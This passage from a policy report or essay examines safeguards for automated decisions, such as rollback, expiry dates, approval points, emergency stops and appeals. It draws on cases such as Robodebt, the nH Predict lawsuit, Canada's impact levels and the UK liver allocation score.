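Suppose an insurer updates the software that recommends refusals, and clinicians, who have to approve each refusal, accept its mistakes. Refusals rise from 80 to 110 per 1,000 requests. If the insurer notices after 14,000 requests, its clinicians have issued 1,540 refusals, about 420 more than they would have with the old version. Restoring the old version takes an hour, but those patients remain without treatment. Nobody knows which 420 refusals are extra, so the insurer has to review all 1,540. At 10 minutes each, this would take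 one reviewer about 34 working days. The insurer could start with the cases that the old version would have approved, to reach many of the affected patients sooner.

A manual fallback drill tests whether staff can do the work without the system. A council could turn PlanAssist off for one day a month, or withhold its draft from a random 5 per cent of applications. It should measure how long the reports take, how many errors they contain and how quickly a queue builds up. The random version gives up only about 5 per cent of the time saved, and it lets the council compare officers' unaided work with their work on drafts. Grid operators can practise in a simulator, since switching off a working controller would put customers at risk.

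### Delays and expiry dates

Another safeguard is to delay a decision's effect so that someone can correct it first. In England, planning permission normally takes effect as soon as the council issues it, but opponents have six weeks to ask a court to review it. If permission to demolish a building took effect only after those six weeks, opponents would have time to go to court while the building was still standing.

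Delay protects people only if the existing situation is tolerable. If an insurer wants to stop paying for a treatment a patient already receives, a two-week delay keeps the treatment going while the patient objects. But a delay in starting a new treatment could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

An expiry date limits how long a system may operate without new permission. WISeR will run through 2031 unless someone stops it. If its authority expired every 12 months, CMS would have to persuade an accountable body to renew it, and opponents would no longer need a majority in both houses of Congress to end it. Renewal can become routine. It also offers no real choice if the agency can no longer work without the system, so before each renewal vote the agency should test whether it can operate without the system and publish the results.

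Permissions for individual tasks can expire as well. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority generally last for a set time or a single session. The programming agent made by Tencent, a Chinese technology company, must get new permission each session to edit files, but users can permanently approve some other commands.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government uses reversibility to help decide how much authority to give software. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make, or help officials make, federal administrative decisions. Provinces run most of Canada's health care and regulate most of its electricity, so the directive is mainly useful here as a model. The April 2023 version, which applied until June 2025, has four impact levels.

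| Level | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Software | No special approval |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | Software | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

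At Level IV, politicians who answer to Parliament must consider the system before anyone uses it. The directive also requires departments to keep every released version of any proprietary software they use and to tell people how to challenge a decision. At Levels III and IV, departments also need plans to keep working if the system fails.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. A 2024 government consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the grading by reversibility but left out the continuity plans. General security rules for departments also cover continuity, but a specific duty would be harder to overlook.

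Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, and its scoring gives reversibility less weight than the table suggests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The 20 questions on impact, which cover reversibility among many other subjects, are worth 52. A system that scored all 52 points and none elsewhere would get 31 per cent, which is only Level II.

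Good safeguards can lower the level too. Suppose a system scores 90 points, or 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available safeguard points, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The score falls to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. Under the April 2023 version, software could then make the final decision. Yet many of these safeguards, such as audit records and privacy checks, do not make the effects easier to reverse.

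Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know which answer is correct. This is a poor response to Collingridge's dilemma, because a new system's long-term effects are the ones a department is least likely to know. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch and review it regularly afterwards, so they can later correct a score that was too low. A simpler protection would be to place any system with potentially irreversible effects in Level III or above, whatever its total score.

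### Singapore's approval points

Singapore's framework applies the same idea to individual actions. The digital ministry launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that use AI agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA advises them to require human approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. It recommends the same for high-stakes decisions, including final decisions in health care, and for unusual behaviour.

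Under this approach, a planning agent could read the drawings, look up policies and draft a report without asking anyone, but it would need an officer's approval before sending the decision to the applicant. Officers would have fewer approvals to give than if they confirmed every step, so they would have more time for each one.

In one of the case studies, the software firm Dayos sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

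Dayos regards every request in the largest group as fully reversible. The settings can be reversed, but their effects may not be. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential file, an engineer can withdraw it, but the person may already have read the file. A hospital that copied this arrangement would have to consider what people could do with the access before anyone noticed the mistake.

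A person approving the irreversible step can also miss an error made earlier. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders that are too large or too small. The final order might look sensible to the approver, so they need to see where the important figures came from as well as the proposed action.

### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop lets a person or an automatic monitor halt a system that is doing harm. Its designers have to decide who may use it, whether it only blocks new actions or also interrupts those under way, and what takes over when the system stops. IMDA recommends halting an agent after a serious alert until a person can assess the problem, and refusing an action by default if the person who should approve it cannot be reached. Both measures are sensible for an agent that is about to delete a database, because they leave the data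 intact.

Suddenly shutting down an AI system that helps run a power grid can itself cause an emergency. Suppose a learned model controls batteries supplying 500 MW, and operators discover that it is behaving strangely. If they switch the batteries off, the grid loses 500 MW at once and its frequency falls. It would be safer for them to disconnect the model and let a simple controller, working within preset limits, hold the batteries' output steady. The controller could then reduce the output by 50 MW a minute, giving other power plants ten minutes to replace it. The batteries would need enough stored energy to last that long, so engineers have to plan for the stop while the system is working normally.

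In health coverage, "refuse by default" could wrongly deny patients treatment if designers applied it to patients' requests. When an insurer's software would refuse a treatment and no clinician is available, the default should be to block the software's refusal. The insurer could approve low-risk requests automatically until the system recovered and send urgent or dangerous ones to its remaining staff first.

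A council could allow any planning officer to stop PlanAssist, because the immediate result would be slower reports. A grid operator should give that power only to trained control-room staff, but at least one of them has to be on duty at all times.

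## Contesting a decision: notice, reasons and appeal

A planning officer who stops PlanAssist protects later applicants, but someone who has already received a refusal needs a way to get it changed. A formal right to contest a decision does little for people who do not know that software shaped it, or who win only after the harm is done.

### What a person needs in order to contest

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing home. Her insurer's software estimates that a patient like her needs 17 days of care, and on day 17 a staff member follows the estimate and stops payment.

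She has to know that the insurer made a decision and that software contributed to it. If the letter mentions only a "clinical review", she will argue about her hip and never ask whether the software compared her with patients who had help at home. The insurer's reasons also have to be specific enough for her to answer. "No longer medically necessary" gives her nothing to dispute, but if the insurer writes that she can climb stairs alone, her therapist can reply that she cannot.

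The reviewer should be independent of the insurer, see the medical record as well as the software's output, and have the power to reverse the decision. The ruling must also come in time. If a patient wins after three months, the insurer can refund any bills she paid, but she cannot get back the weeks of therapy she missed. Where stopping care would do immediate harm, the insurer should keep paying until the first independent ruling. Some people would appeal just to get the extra days of care, so that ruling should be quick.

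Older government software often failed these conditions. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, describes several cases. Benefits systems in California and Texas cut people off without warning. Those in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step), so officials could not have given proper reasons.

A hearing may not help if the person running it trusts the computer. US courts disqualify hearing officers who have a personal connection to a party, but not those with automation bias. Citron would train officers to recognise this bias and make them explain in detail which computer findings they relied on. Requiring explanations looks more promising, because training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice.

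### Why one case undercounts the benefit

When US courts decide how much of a hearing the government owes someone, they weigh the person's interest, the probable benefit of extra procedure and the government's interests, including cost. This test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Citron argues that it works badly for software if a court considers only the case before it.

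Suppose experts would charge $60,000 to examine a benefits system and have a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault. The claimant stands to lose $4,000. The expected benefit is

for this claimant: 0.1 × $4,000 = $400

for 1,000 people affected by the same fault: 0.1 × 1,000 × $4,000 = $400,000.

The examination looks far too expensive in the first calculation but worthwhile in the second. Courts weigh more than money, but the same problem arises with any benefit that other people share. Citron contrasts this with a 1975 case about school suspensions, in which giving nine students full hearings would have meant paying for one for every suspension, whereas an agency has to correct its software only once.

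She assumes that the agency will make the correction for everyone. Her argument is also stronger for fixed rules than for learned models, since retraining a model to fix one error can introduce others. Still, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* similarly argues that challenging one decision made with modern AI in government can uncover errors that affect many people, and save money in the long run.

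### A right to contest AI decisions

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on checking whole systems, often before anyone uses them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions.

Kaminski and Urban base the right to contest AI decisions on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but would extend it to decisions by private companies, which that guarantee generally does not cover. They look for models in systems that already handle large numbers of disputes, including the US procedure for credit card charges. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until it does, it may not try to collect the disputed amount.

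The card rules work without a court because they define a billing error, set deadlines and suspend the payment. Suspending a health coverage decision helps only patients whose care has already started, so other patients would depend much more on a short deadline.

### European law on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some decisions but gives little detail on how to do so. Article 22 generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In the third, the law must contain suitable safeguards.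 The rules are stricter for decisions that use health data.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee sign everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, and the lender might have been unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

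A system can therefore count as the decision-maker even if its formal role is only to recommend. The same reasoning could apply to an insurer's estimate of how long a patient needs care if staff nearly always follow the estimate. It is less likely to apply where a reviewer reads the full record and makes a separate judgement, which gives organisations a reason to ensure that reviewers do so.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims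 that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

With this kind of explanation, the insurer might tell the woman in the nursing home that her estimate would have been 24 days if her record had said she needed help on the stairs. She would then know which entry to check, but not whether needing help on the stairs should affect the estimate that much.

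If a high-risk AI system's output led to a decision that significantly affected someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not solely automated. But this right covers only the uses listed in Annex III and excludes critical infrastructure, which includes electricity supply.

| AI-assisted decision | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
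|---|---|---|
| Public authority finds a patient ineligible for care | Applies if the decision is solely automated or staff draw strongly on a score | Applies |
| Council refuses an extension | Same condition | Does not apply, because planning is not on the list |
| Grid operator disconnects a district | Usually does not apply, because the decision is not about an individual's data | Does not apply, because of the exception |

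Security may explain the exception, since a detailed account of a grid's protections could help an attacker. But an operator could explain why one district lost power before another without publishing its relay settings. Article 86 also entitles people only to an explanation, so they need other law to appeal. It is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, when the postponed rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

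### The United Kingdom's lighter rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make significant decisions by software alone on almost any lawful basis for using personal data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.

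The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result. This is a better test than whether somebody signed the decision, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

British law now relies less on restricting automated decisions in advance and more on people objecting afterwards. The change probably matters little to an insurer that uses medical records. Data protection law would now restrict a council less if it wanted to decide applications for home extensions by software alone, though planning law would still have to allow it. If an officer meaningfully reviews a PlanAssist draft, the Act's safeguards do not apply, and a refused applicant has to use the ordinary planning appeal.

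### What Medicare appeals reveal

A system that relies on objections works only if people object. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows that they rarely do in private Medicare plans. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

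Appealed: 4.1 million × 0.115 ≈ 472,000

Overturned: 472,000 × 0.807 ≈ 381,000

Never appealed: 4.1 million − 472,000 ≈ 3.63 million

The 80.7 per cent does not necessarily apply to the denials nobody appealed, because people choose which denials to appeal. A doctor with a strong case is more likely to spend an hour on the paperwork than one who expects to lose. Applying the rate to the unappealed denials gives 2.9 million, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many more requests insurers wrongly denied. Two very different sets of 1,000 denials could produce the published rates, if reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

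| | Few denials are wrong | Most denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials appealed and overturned | 93 | 93 |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Success rate of appeals | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong denials nobody appealed | 107 | 707 |

The figures alone show only that between 9 and 98 per cent of all denials would have been overturned if everyone had appealed. KFF adds that some of the original requests may have lacked necessary documents. In those cases the insurer could have been right to refuse on the evidence it had and to approve once the doctor sent the rest, but the patient still had to wait.

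The rates also vary widely. KFF found that 51.0 per cent of appeals succeeded at Kaiser and 95.5 per cent at Centene. In Original Medicare, 28.7 per cent of first appeals succeeded in 2022. The insurers' figures are not broken down by type of treatment or by whether the denial involved AI.

Independent doctors could estimate how often unappealed denials are wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. With 1,000 cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Some bills in Congress would instead penalise insurers whose denials are overturned too often on appeal. Since the insurer decides the first appeal, it could avoid the penalty by rejecting more appeals.

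### The dispute over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the insurer with the highest denial rate in KFF's comparison, shows how hard it is to establish what role software played. It concerns nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much nursing or rehabilitation they will need after leaving hospital. The tool is nominally decision support, but the patients and families who sued in November 2023 say it replaced doctors' judgement.

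The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth made staff follow the software under threat of dismissal, and that patients who won an appeal immediately received another denial. The plaintiffs also allege that the company paid the few claims that neared the end of the four-level appeals process to keep them out of court. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT had reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days.

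UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool only as a guide. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), it rejects the central allegations, including the allegation of repeated denials.

No court has found that the software made the decisions or that its estimates were wrong. In February 2025 the judge let the patients sue without finishing the appeals process. Assuming their allegations were true, as judges must at this stage, he concluded that finishing the process would be futile and that the harm could not be repaired later. He dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The other two concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

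The surviving claims are much narrower than the public argument about the software. The patients could win by showing that the software replaced the doctors they were promised, even if its estimates were accurate, but could lose if doctors made the decisions, however badly. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge required UnitedHealth to produce documents on the software's purpose, design and use, but not its source code, data or rules. She postponed deciding whether the software makes coverage decisions.

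The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company behind the software. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not separate the effect of the software from the effect of a new company managing the care.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) would make the case ready for trial in about December 2027, and a *Minute Entry* (2026) has since postponed one of the earlier deadlines. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first plaintiff, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle in May 2022. A judgment may compensate his family and change the insurer's practices, but it will come too late to affect his care.

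### Robodebt and the limit of individual appeals

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that even a successful appeal may leave the system unchanged. From 2015 to 2019 the government used automated income averaging to claim that people on benefits had received too much. The software applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data. After the full online launch in 2016, it could calculate a debt for someone who did not supply wage records, without an official examining the case.

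The rule took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Take someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$13,000, so the software assumed they had earned A$500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate

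false debt = 13 fortnights × (A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$2,600.

The person owed nothing. To prove it, they might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He and other members made further rulings against such debts. The government accepted the result in each case but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the legal question would have received wider scrutiny. Because the tribunal did not routinely publish first-tier rulings, other people who received debt letters had little chance of learning that the argument had worked.

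The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling. Shortly afterwards, the Federal Court declared one woman's debt invalid. When the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

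The tribunal gave the people who appealed an independent reviewer and the right answer, which is what an individual appeal is supposed to do. But the government could keep going despite losing every appeal, as long as most people paid. Citron's calculation has the same weakness, because a correction helps other people only if somebody makes the agency apply it to them.

### Making one challenge count for other people

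Publishing rulings is the cheapest remedy, though it does little for people who never appeal. In 2023, the royal commission that investigated Robodebt recommended publishing first-tier social security rulings that contained significant legal conclusions. Publication would have let later claimants use Carney's reasoning, and journalists might have noticed the pattern sooner.

Automatic review would reach them. If a tribunal found a fault in a rule or software, the agency would have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, either to appeal or to suspend the rule or software and reopen every case it had affected. In March 2017 this would have forced the Australian government to defend averaging on appeal or stop using it. An agency could reasonably object that one mistaken ruling might reopen thousands of sound decisions, which is why it should be able to appeal first. Like a rollback, automatic review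 depends on records of which version handled each case.

Group actions let people with small losses share the cost of lawyers and experts, and they let a judge examine the whole system. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right for affected people to contest AI systems. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can already sue over breaches of certain laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. But group cases are slow. Nearly three years after the nH Predict plaintiffs sued, the court in Minnesota still has not decided whether they may represent other patients.

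### Harm spread over many people

Grid and planning decisions are harder to contest when each person loses only a little. If a grid controller repeatedly chose one district for power cuts and cost each of its 50,000 households €15, the total loss would be €750,000, but no household would have a financial reason to spend €2,000 on a lawyer and sue alone. Households might not even know that software had chosen their district, and they would generally not be entitled to an explanation under Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

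A public body with a duty to represent customers is better placed to bring such a case. Connecticut's consumer counsel, who asked the state's regulator to review utilities' use of AI, has this role. Such a body needs access to the record of disconnections, money for experts and the right to demand a ruling from the regulator. Consumer organisations could do some of this work, but they can sue only if the operator has broken a law, and an operator whose controller follows a badly chosen priority may not have broken one.

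In English planning, the people harmed by an approval are often not the ones who applied for it. If hundreds of AI-assisted approvals for paved gardens together caused a street to flood, residents would struggle to trace the flooding to any one approval. They can challenge a permission in court, and an individual who loses an environmental case normally pays no more than £5,000 towards the other side's costs. But by the time the street floods, the six-week deadline for challenging most of the permissions will have passed.

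Residents in this position need to challenge the drainage policy or the way the tool applies it. A council could commit to reviewing a sample of the tool's cases and answering in public whenever a set number of residents, perhaps 200, demand it. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article that Citron co-wrote, argues that agencies should adopt such tools only when they strengthen the basis of the agency's legitimacy. The council would then have to consider the cumulative effects before adopting the tool, instead of waiting for residents to prove them.

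## Public control over the system and its priorities

A successful appeal usually leaves the underlying rule unchanged. In the United States, doctors who think a patient's score understates how urgently she needs a liver can ask a national board for a higher one, as UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* explains. To change the formula for everyone, they have to persuade the national transplant network to revise its policy, after public comment. Similarly, a planning appeal decides whether one extension can go ahead, but not how much weight planners should give to neighbours' light in every case.

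Organ allocation is a good example of choosing a system's priorities, because organs are always scarce and officials have to write the priorities down as numbers. The formulas are scoring rules, not autonomous AI, so they cannot choose their own goals, and the same information always produces the same score. If a learned model did the ranking, someone would still have to choose the priorities, but outsiders would find them harder to see.

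### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. The score applies to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half the supply. Most other livers go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Children and people whose liver has suddenly failed have separate priority lists.

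NHS Blood and Transplant calculates the score as the difference between two estimates:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

The estimates use 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to a blog post on the BMJ's site. A patient can therefore rank first for one liver and much lower for the next.

Software decides which patient is offered a donated liver first. That offer is an automated decision, but the transplant still depends on the patient's doctors, who can decline the liver, and on surgeons, who inspect it before operating. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives a median of two offers to named patients per donor, so the first offer often does not lead to a transplant.

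The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025), a guide for patients, describes three goals the health service considered. It could give each liver to the patient in greatest need, which keeps deaths on the waiting list low but may use livers on people who will not live long afterwards. It could choose whoever would live longest with the liver, which leaves the sickest patients waiting. Or it could choose whoever would gain the most life from the transplant, which is the goal it adopted. Better statistics could help the health service achieve any of these goals, but could not show which is fairest.

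### Why younger patients waited longer

In 2023 the BBC found from NHS figures that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*. The five-year limit explains much of this gap. Modelling with patient records from Edinburgh's transplant unit produced these median predictions.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
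|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, counting five years at most | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The maximum is five years, or about 1,826 days, and both groups come close to it once they have a new liver. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how soon the formula predicts someone would die without one, and it predicts much earlier deaths for older patients. Yet the standard measures of disease severity did not differ between the two age groups.

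Suppose a transplant would let a 35-year-old live 25 years instead of 2, and a 65-year-old live 12 years instead of 6 months. Over five years, the younger patient gains 3 years and the older one 4.5, so the older patient ranks first. Over their whole lives, the gains are 23 years and 11.5 years, and the order reverses. NHSBT had a reason to use a short period, because doctors find it hard to predict how long anyone will live after a transplant. But by choosing five years, it also chose to ignore the decades a young patient might gain.

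Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that an algorithm's score would decide her case. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes her efforts to understand it, drawing on a Financial Times investigation. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of the algorithm. Someone in her position could hardly have contested the score, let alone the five-year limit.

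The scheme's defenders also have good evidence. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that fewer people died on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups. Later results are less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent, and the pandemic disrupted some of those years.

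A patient could accept all these results and still object to the scheme. Giving more livers to older patients may be right if the purpose is to prevent deaths over the next few years, but it looks like a mistake if the purpose is to gain as many years of life as possible.

### Who controls the liver formula

Clinicians have most of the formal influence over the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* give votes on liver policy to two clinicians from each transplant centre and a representative for child patients. Officials from the health departments may attend but not vote. Senior NHSBT staff make the final decisions. NHSBT has discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings, but those groups have no vote either.

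This arrangement lets people who understand the disease make the choice and correct the formula quickly. In May 2023, after a discussion among the clinicians who monitor the scheme, NHSBT stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although this was a statistically significant predictor in its models for patients without cancer. That may well have been sensible, since a fact can predict survival without being a fair basis for allocating a liver. But such a change affects how patients are ranked, and few people outside the transplant community would have known about it.

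A software change can also alter priorities without anyone intending it. When NHSBT launched new kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected how many patients appeared in the ranking, and NHSBT removed it eight days later.

NHSBT reviewed the whole scheme in 2024 and 2025 and surveyed patients and the public. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by patient charities, called for independent experts to check the calculation and for NHSBT to explain it openly. PSC Support represents people with a long-term bile duct disease, many of whom become ill young. Its *Response to the NLOS Review* reports that NHSBT's review recommended a score based on need and advised against using age as an unadjusted factor. Patients and families could comment on the draft recommendations at an online meeting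 in September 2025. Later that year, NHSBT's statisticians were still helping to evaluate and implement changes.

The public had a real opportunity to influence this review, but it came seven years after the scheme began, and NHSBT was free to reject what people said.

### How one weight can reverse a ranking

The US transplant network asked people about priorities before it adopted its newer system, continuous distribution, which ranks patients by their total points across several criteria. The network began using it for lungs in March 2023. A patient can score up to 25 points for urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 20 for being under 18 and 15 for biological disadvantages such as a rare blood type. Another 10 depend on how easily the lungs can reach the patient, and 5 go to people who have donated an organ.

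To help choose such weights, the network ran an exercise open to doctors, patients and the general public. Participants compared two criteria at a time and said which mattered more, and by how much. If urgency and distance were the only criteria, and someone considered urgency three times as important, their answer would convert to weights of 75 per cent for urgency and 25 per cent for distance. With more criteria, the method combines many such comparisons.

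Suppose two patients need the same lungs and only urgency and expected survival count. On a scale of 0 to 100, Anna scores 90 for urgency and 50 for survival, while Ben scores 60 and 85.

| | Urgency 60%, survival 40% | Urgency 50%, survival 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (0.6 × 90) + (0.4 × 50) = 74 | (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 50) = 70 |
| Ben | (0.6 × 60) + (0.4 × 85) = 70 | (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 85) = 72.5 |
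| First offer | Anna | Ben |

Neither patient has changed, but their ranking depends on the weight given to urgency. Anna ranks first when that weight is above about 54 per cent, and Ben ranks first when it is below. If Anna appealed, her real complaint would be about the weight, but a reviewer could check her test results and the arithmetic, find both correct, and have no reason to change the outcome.

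The network's board made the final decision on the weights, after a committee had considered the participants' answers alongside computer simulations of how many patients would die and published a proposal for comment. Participants also chose to take part, so their average answer may not match the public's. Still, the network put the trade-off to people in terms they could understand while it could still change its plans. UK patients mostly got their chance after the scheme had started.

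### Whose verdict binds anyone

A public consultation can look much the same whether or not anyone has to act on it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades public processes by how much power the authority gives up. At the first level, the process only informs the authority. At the next, its decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set beforehand. Higher up, the decision binds the authority, and at the level above that, certain events also start the process automatically. At the top level, the process also controls its own rules. NHSBT's liver review was at the first level.

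| Method | When the public or its representatives act | Does the verdict bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative approval | Before use, and again if the approval expires | Yes, if the law requires approval |
| Impact assessment | Before use and after major changes | It may trigger duties, but rarely prohibits the system |
| Public register | During use | No, because it gives information and no verdict |
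| Citizens' assembly | Usually before a major choice | Rarely |
| Standing panel | Throughout use | Only if a law or contract gives it power |

Legislative approval has the strongest democratic claim, but a legislature can easily approve a system's purpose and leave the important numbers to someone else. It may also have no chance to consider the system before it starts, as happened when Medicare launched WISeR without submitting it to Congress. For a liver allocation scheme, Parliament could approve the goal, the period over which the formula counts survival and any use of age, and require a new vote to change them. It would not need to approve every survival estimate.

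In an impact assessment, an agency predicts the harm a system could cause and plans how to prevent it. Canada's rules and the EU AI Act both assign this task to the agency that wants to use the system. In Canada, the result determines which safeguards a department must use. Under the EU AI Act, public bodies will have to assess how most high-risk systems affect people's fundamental rights and notify a regulator, but they will not need its permission. The duty excludes safety components in the electricity supply.

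Public registers list the systems an authority uses, what they are for and whom to contact. UK government departments must publish such records for many of their algorithmic tools, but publication is voluntary for councils. If the liver score had been in a register and Sarah Meredith had found it there, she would have known about it sooner, and a journalist or charity could have asked about the five-year limit, but the register itself would have changed nothing. Registers would be more useful if they listed the priorities built into each system and the date of each change.

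Citizens' assemblies bring together a group of people, usually selected by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence and discuss a question for several days. In 2003 NICE, the body that recommends treatments for the health service in England, asked its council of 30 citizens whether a patient's age should count. They thought NICE should not value health more at one age than another, but could consider age where it predicted a treatment's benefit or risk. NICE did not have to agree. Their answer would not have settled the liver dispute, because the liver formula uses age to make that kind of prediction. An assembly would have to consider the five-year limit itself and who gained and lost from it.

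A government can give an assembly's advice more force by putting it to a binding vote. Ireland held its 2018 referendum on abortion after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution. Few technical rules justify a referendum, but a legislature could promise to vote on an assembly's proposal within six months.

How participants are selected can itself be disputed. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, cite criticism of the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate change. On grounds of fairness, its selection algorithm left out people from Pacific Island states, which are among the places climate change affects most. Selecting people in proportion to world population is fair in one sense, but it can exclude a small group with a lot at stake.

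### Panels with the power to suspend

A citizens' assembly usually disbands after reporting, but developers may update the software the following month. A standing panel could continue to monitor the system. West Midlands Police in England has had a committee since 2019 that publishes advice on its data-analysis tools, but the force can reject it.

In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) proposes permanent groups to oversee a city's AI, with rules on what they may decide and when they should refer a problem to someone else. Contracts for the systems would expire unless the city renewed them. No city has yet shown that the arrangement works. In Mushkani's research in Montréal, where 28 residents rated pictures of streets, discussion brought people closer together on some criteria but left real disagreements. This suggests that the groups would need a rule for making decisions when members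 still disagree.

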